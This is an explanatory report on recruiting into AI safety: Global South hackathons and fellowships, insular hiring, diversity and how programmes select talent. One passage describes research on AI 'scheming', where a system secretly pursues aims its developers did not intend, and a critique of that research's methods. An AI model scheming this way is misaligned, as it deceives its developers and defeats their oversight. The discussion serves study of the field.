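Fellowships can only help people who already know enough to apply. In June 2026, the non-profit Apart Research held a Global South AI Safety Hackathon with local groups in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. "Global South" loosely refers to the lower- and middle-income countries of these regions.

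AI Safety México ran two of the sites, in Mérida and Guadalajara. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 took part, and they submitted 19 projects. Most were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. Many expected to build a product, so mentors had to steer them towards research questions. One project went on to Apart's fellowship.

Free venues and unpaid organisers kept the cost of the Mexican hackathon to about $35 per person. One Cape Town fellow cost nearly 600 times as much. Hackathons look like a cheap way to reach newcomers, but a weekend cannot replace three months with a mentor. The Mexican event also depended on existing institutions, as most participants came from two partner universities.

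*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey were trying to move into AI safety work. The organiser rightly advises caution about this figure, since people often leave such events with plans they later drop. The organiser also argues that the community needs a paid person to keep it going between events.

A camp in South Africa in November 2024 has somewhat better follow-up data. According to a report on Manifund, a third of the 24 participants later applied for entry-level positions, including Anthropic's fellowship. All of them passed the first screening, but only about two people (8% of participants) got further. Other participants founded AI safety groups at two South African universities. The camp seems to have prepared people to apply, but most who did apply did not get through the later stages, which are highly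 selective for all applicants.

### Jobs at home or abroad

Programmes in the established hubs publish encouraging employment figures. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and a forum post, *Astra Fellowship*, says 80% of Astra's first cohort found full-time AI safety jobs. Both programmes choose people who already have good prospects, so the figures don't show how much the training helped.

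The regional programmes described here have no comparable published figures, so nobody can say how many graduates found work in their own region, moved to a hub or left the field. Singapore's first fellowship was due to finish only on 4 December 2026, and the second one in Cape Town is still running. Results are also hard to find for programmes in India and for those aimed at women. The lack of results for women's programmes is unfortunate because MATS's figures suggest that most of the shortage of women arises before anyone applies, which is where outreach should help most.

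Organisers' accounts suggest that many people have to leave their home region to work in AI safety. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey by a Brazilian researcher, concludes that Latin American training programmes mostly send people abroad. The researcher found no university laboratory in the region devoted to technical alignment research. Two of the best-known training programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed.

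Buenos Aires is the main exception. Its AI safety hub has about 200 members and runs courses, weekly workshops and a six-month scholarship with a stipend and a mentor. Members have published research, some of it with established researchers abroad. But they do much of this work at hackathons and as volunteers, and the author argues that a permanent laboratory would let them build on it.

Most of the money for the region's safety programmes comes from foreign donors linked to EA. The author estimates that Coefficient Giving has provided roughly $800,000. The author warns that local institutions may hesitate to join something that looks like an outsider's project. Relying on so few donors also makes the programmes fragile. When FTX collapsed, EA groups in the region had to cancel outreach.

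Moving abroad may be good for the person and for AI safety research as a whole, but it is worse for a programme that set out to build expertise in its own region, because the people who could have mentored the next group have left.

South Africa offers slightly more to those who stay. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes a new laboratory at the University of Cape Town with Canadian and British government support, and the Cape Town fellowship advertised the chance of a longer position there. The number of posts is unclear. Researchers can also work locally for foreign clients. For example, about two people from the 2024 camp contributed to evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute, which has since awarded AI Safety South Africa $134,000 for research on how to evaluate AI models.

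## What insular recruiting costs and what it protects

Stipends, regional fellowships and outreach use money and mentors' time that could go to applicants the network already knows. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what goes wrong when a field recruits mainly from one circle, and on what the field would lose by no longer doing so.

### Shared mistakes

People with the same training and reading tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each researcher estimates some quantity, such as how often a safety method fails, with a typical error of 1. If their errors are independent, averaging ten estimates reduces the typical error to 0.32, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.10. If the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of 0.25, those figures become 0.57 and 0.51, so adding 90 similar people to the first ten barely helps. Adding three people whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's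 would reduce the error from 0.57 to about 0.41, if the group weighted the estimates sensibly.

An EA member who wrote about the years 2015 to 2020 made the best-known case that this happens in EA. People who agree work together with less friction, so a movement that prizes efficiency prefers value-aligned recruits. Its leaders then fund and hire people who think like them, and those who don't fit in leave or never apply. Members still argue about details, but anyone who questions a basic assumption risks seeming not to understand it. The writer thought this especially dangerous for EA because nobody knows exactly what "the most good" is, so the movement needs criticism of its aims as well as its methods.

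The writer admitted that the evidence for this was thin. In a 2019 survey, 81% of EA members favoured consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right, compared with about 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. The gap could be a sign of groupthink, or EA members could be right. It is also weak evidence about AI safety researchers, many of whom don't belong to EA.

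When another forum post made a similar complaint about AI safety, several people denied that the field was a monoculture. One pointed out that leading researchers, including Stuart Russell, accept only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe. Another said they had started working on AI safety before they read *Superintelligence*, even though they disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. The post's author thought such people were rare, but nobody in the exchange had counted them.

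Research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend, provides a more specific test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers who had raised the animals almost as their own children collected such anecdotes without checking how often these combinations occurred by chance.

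Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on scheming, including a reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They also wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that a small, tight-knit group of overlapping authors produced most of the papers, and they warned of "researcher bias and 'groupthink'". They take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence about it. Their criticism covers the studies available by mid-2025. A researcher who helped to start this line of work welcomed the criticism and agreed that later studies should be more rigorous.

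The ape research also shows that insiders can correct a field. Herb Terrace initially hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. He changed his mind when his recordings of Nim's sessions showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Terrace needed better methods and a willingness to publish a disappointing result, but not a different background. Summerfield and colleagues are also insiders, working at the UK AI Security Institute, one of the field's largest employers. Broader recruiting may make such corrections more likely, but control conditions and independent replication would address the errors more directly.

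### Narrow agendas and lost trust

A closed network can also leave whole subjects to other researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measured the separation between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The study used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

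The divide between safety and ethics research is real but incomplete. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. But about half of those who had written two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. The network leaves out everyone with only one paper, which excludes many of the newcomers that broader recruiting would bring in.

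*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) compared what AI safety and AI ethics papers study. It used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, and the final sample contained 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics in 2025. But only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

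Part of this gap comes from the definitions, which put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. Silva acknowledges this and also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of field. Only three described racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English. Those are side effects of safety methods, so safety researchers have good reason to study them.

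Safety papers were concentrated in a few areas. Interpretability accounted for 35% of them, while scheming, dangerous abilities, biological risk and the control of untrustworthy models together made up 1.3%. This balance is strange for a field concerned with catastrophe, though the sample excludes preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on those subjects appears.

Neither study shows that recruitment determines what researchers study. Funders' priorities, conference reviewers and access to models could produce the same pattern, and people may choose a field because they already care about its subjects. However, Silva did most of this work on a fellowship at BASE, the programme for Black researchers, which hints at a causal link. A single case proves little, but supporters of broader recruiting predict this kind of change in subject.

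Insularity can also make outsiders less willing to believe the field's results. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had long felt the kind of suspicion you would feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored their conferences and reinvented existing methods. If they are right, the field is duplicating work as well as losing goodwill.

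In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that critics on the ethics side describe alignment researchers as mostly highly educated white men from elite institutions, and doubt that such a group can speak for humanity's general interest. Bristow and colleagues reply that the ethics and alignment camps are stereotypes, because the two groups overlap and people within each disagree. Many people in both groups also want similar regulation and distrust technology companies. Better contact between existing researchers might restore some trust even if recruitment doesn't change.

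### What shared aims protect

Supporters of hiring for value alignment worry that as organisations grow, managers may try to advance their own careers by exaggerating results or asking for staff their teams don't need. A manager who wants the organisation's mission to succeed has a reason not to do this. Supporters also worry about gradual drift, in which each new group of recruits cares slightly less about the original purpose and then chooses the next group.

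A further problem for AI safety is that its training is also useful for building more powerful AI. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter described helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect of this recruiting was that one participant decided to work on AI safety, then left a job outside machine learning to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

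That discussion followed *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), in which Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field should grow rapidly and needs more founders and training programmes. He dismissed the fear of dilution because programmes can keep their standards high. A commenter with experience of judging grants replied that this gets harder as a field grows, because once membership brings money and status, applicants learn to display whatever selectors look for, and each sign of quality becomes less informative. The commenter thought that the typical MATS participant had become worse over several cohorts, and that half could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

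Kidd disagreed, saying that technical ability had risen while the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The acceptance rate doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the critic's argument also predicts a flood of applicants. Mentors' ratings don't resolve it either, since MATS's later analyses show them roughly flat from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0. Someone who took part in cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 thought quality had fallen slightly, although the earlier cohort also had more very weak participants. A few people in cohort 8.0 seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. This is one person's impression, and it suggests a milder decline than the critic described.

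Stricter tests of value alignment might not help much, because it is easier to learn the expected opinions than to fake good research. A programme that rewards agreement may therefore attract the people those tests are meant to exclude.

"Value alignment" can mean caring about preventing harm from AI, agreeing with the community about what causes that harm, or belonging to the community. A recruit can care without agreeing, and can do both without belonging. An employer that wants to guard against self-serving behaviour mainly needs people who care, so an information-security specialist who wants to prevent AI disasters but finds EA philosophy pointless would be a perfectly good hire.

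Agreement about causes matters more for people who set research priorities. It also affects whether recruits end up advancing risky AI, because someone who cares deeply about the danger may join an AI company believing this is the best way to reduce it. But people who agree tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring agreement can hide flaws in an organisation's strategy as well as protect it. Belonging to EA is useful only as weak evidence of the other two, because people can enjoy being part of a community without sharing its aims, and many who share those aims have never encountered it.

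Critics say that employers often confuse these things and so undervalue experience. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that many jobs favour a start-up background when people could have learned the same skills elsewhere. Another had heard several people use the phrase "too rigid and rule-bound" in conversations about moving into the field.

The little evidence on results is mixed. One advocate of hiring more outside experts at Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several EA organisations, reviewed the charity's major problems and noted whether such experts had helped. Outsiders had done better than EA members in some cases and worse in about as many. A second person did a similar review and also found mixed results. Organisations often call in experts only after something has gone wrong, which may make outsiders look worse than they are. Still, these reviews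 don't support a general rule that either experience or shared values should come first.

### If a few people do most of the valuable work

Many people in the field defend strict selection by arguing that talent is unequal. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes talent as often "heavy-tailed", meaning that the top performers are considerably more productive than their peers, and adds that the gap between the best and second-best candidates for a job is often significant. If so, failing to attract the best candidate does as much harm as choosing the wrong one, so the same premise also supports searching widely.

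Suppose a programme has one place and can always identify the best applicant. How much a wider search helps then depends on how ability is distributed. In a normal distribution, most people are near the average and extreme ability is very rare. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, doubling the level of ability cuts the share of people above it to a quarter.

| Equally able applicants | Expected best, normal (standard deviations above average) | Expected best, Pareto (multiples of the average) |
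|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 3.44 | 40 |

In the normal case, doubling the pool raises the best applicant's expected score by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that score would rise from about 149 to about 152. In the Pareto case, the best applicant's expected score grows with the square root of the number of applicants, so doubling the pool raises it by 41%. The expected scores of the second-best, third-best and lower-ranked applicants rise by the same percentage.

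These figures assume that the additional applicants are drawn independently from the same ability distribution as the original ones. If the existing network already attracts most of the strongest candidates, the second thousand will add less. The assumption is more reasonable if the network misses people for reasons unrelated to ability, such as where they live. 80,000 Hours does not measure the distribution for AI safety, and the exponent of 2 is only illustrative.

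Imperfect screening shrinks the gain from a larger pool. In the normal case, if a normally distributed test score has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, choosing the top scorer gives only half the improvement, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the Pareto case, suppose reviewers find the best of 1,000 applicants half the time and otherwise pick at random. Their choice is then worth about 14.5 times the average. With 2,000 applicants, they must find the best one at least 35% of the time to do as well. If fatigue from the extra reading lowers their success rate to 25%, the larger pool makes the result worse.

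Insular recruiting gives a programme a smaller pool but better information about each candidate. A wide search helps most when the programme can also judge strangers well, for example through work trials. If it can't, outreach that doubles the number of applications may achieve very little.

### Too few places, and for the wrong jobs

Even perfect screening does not increase the number of places. A fellowship with 100 places that attracts 4,000 applicants instead of 2,000 has to reject another 2,000 people. Kidd reports that the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 50% from would-be mentors and even faster from would-be fellows. On these figures, outreach to beginners was adding applicants to the group that was already growing fastest.

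MATS, however, accepted only 27% of the mentors who applied for its winter 2026 programme, so a lack of volunteers does not fully explain the shortage. Some of the others presumably lacked the experience or a suitable project, but money, office space and MATS's own standards probably also limit the number of places. Broader recruiting could relieve the shortage if it brought in experienced people who can supervise others, instead of more beginners.

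Existing training places also favour research. A 2025 forum post by a former participant in a pre-university fellowship argued that training programmes select and produce researchers when the field has a greater need for other people. It cited a survey of 25 EA leaders, who ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. The writer knew of only three fellowships for non-researchers among more than 20 full-time programmes, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. A research fellowship also shows commitment, which gives its graduates an advantage even in jobs unrelated to research.

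More recent figures are consistent with this. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes would train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 other fellows. It also describes an organisation that received thousands of applications for its policy fellowship but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it. 80,000 Hours does field-building, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

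Some experienced employers defend the preference for researchers. One commenter who had done a lot of hiring would choose a MATS graduate over an experienced manager with a business degree, because technical people can learn to manage, while a manager without technical knowledge would struggle to set research priorities. The commenter set a low bar for value alignment and had hired several people who looked less committed to EA. The argument for technical knowledge is good for research managers but much weaker for event organisers, accountants or press officers, who don't set research priorities.

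Limited places make it harder to agree on whom a programme should represent. Some people think field-builders should aim to match the existing pool of qualified people rather than the general population. Suppose 750 men and 250 women apply for 100 places, and ability is distributed the same way in both groups. Choosing on ability alone would give about 25 places to women. To fill half the places with women, the programme would have to accept 20% of the women and under 7% of the men, and would turn away some men who were stronger than some of the women it admitted.

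That drawback arises when a programme sets a target for places. It can instead set a target for applicants and then judge everyone by the same standard. An applicant target suits the evidence from MATS, where women and men passed at similar rates but far fewer women applied. The "qualified pool" also depends on the job, since lawyers and teachers are a very different group from machine-learning engineers. Comparing the people selected with today's pool is a reasonable way to check whether selectors are fair, but it is a poor guide to where outreach should go.

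The same dispute arises over geography. A South African organiser who had moved to Boston argued that EA should concentrate on the people with the most influence or potential, partly because flying someone to a conference from South Africa or India often cost about four times as much as bringing someone local, and partly because the movement was nowhere near running out of potential recruits in the United States and Britain. Others replied that money goes further in poorer countries and that many projects need local knowledge and contacts. That reply is stronger for AI governance, where officials have to persuade their own governments, than for technical research that someone could do equally well in Nairobi or London. For technical research, the case for a regional programme rests more on finding able people the established hubs would miss.
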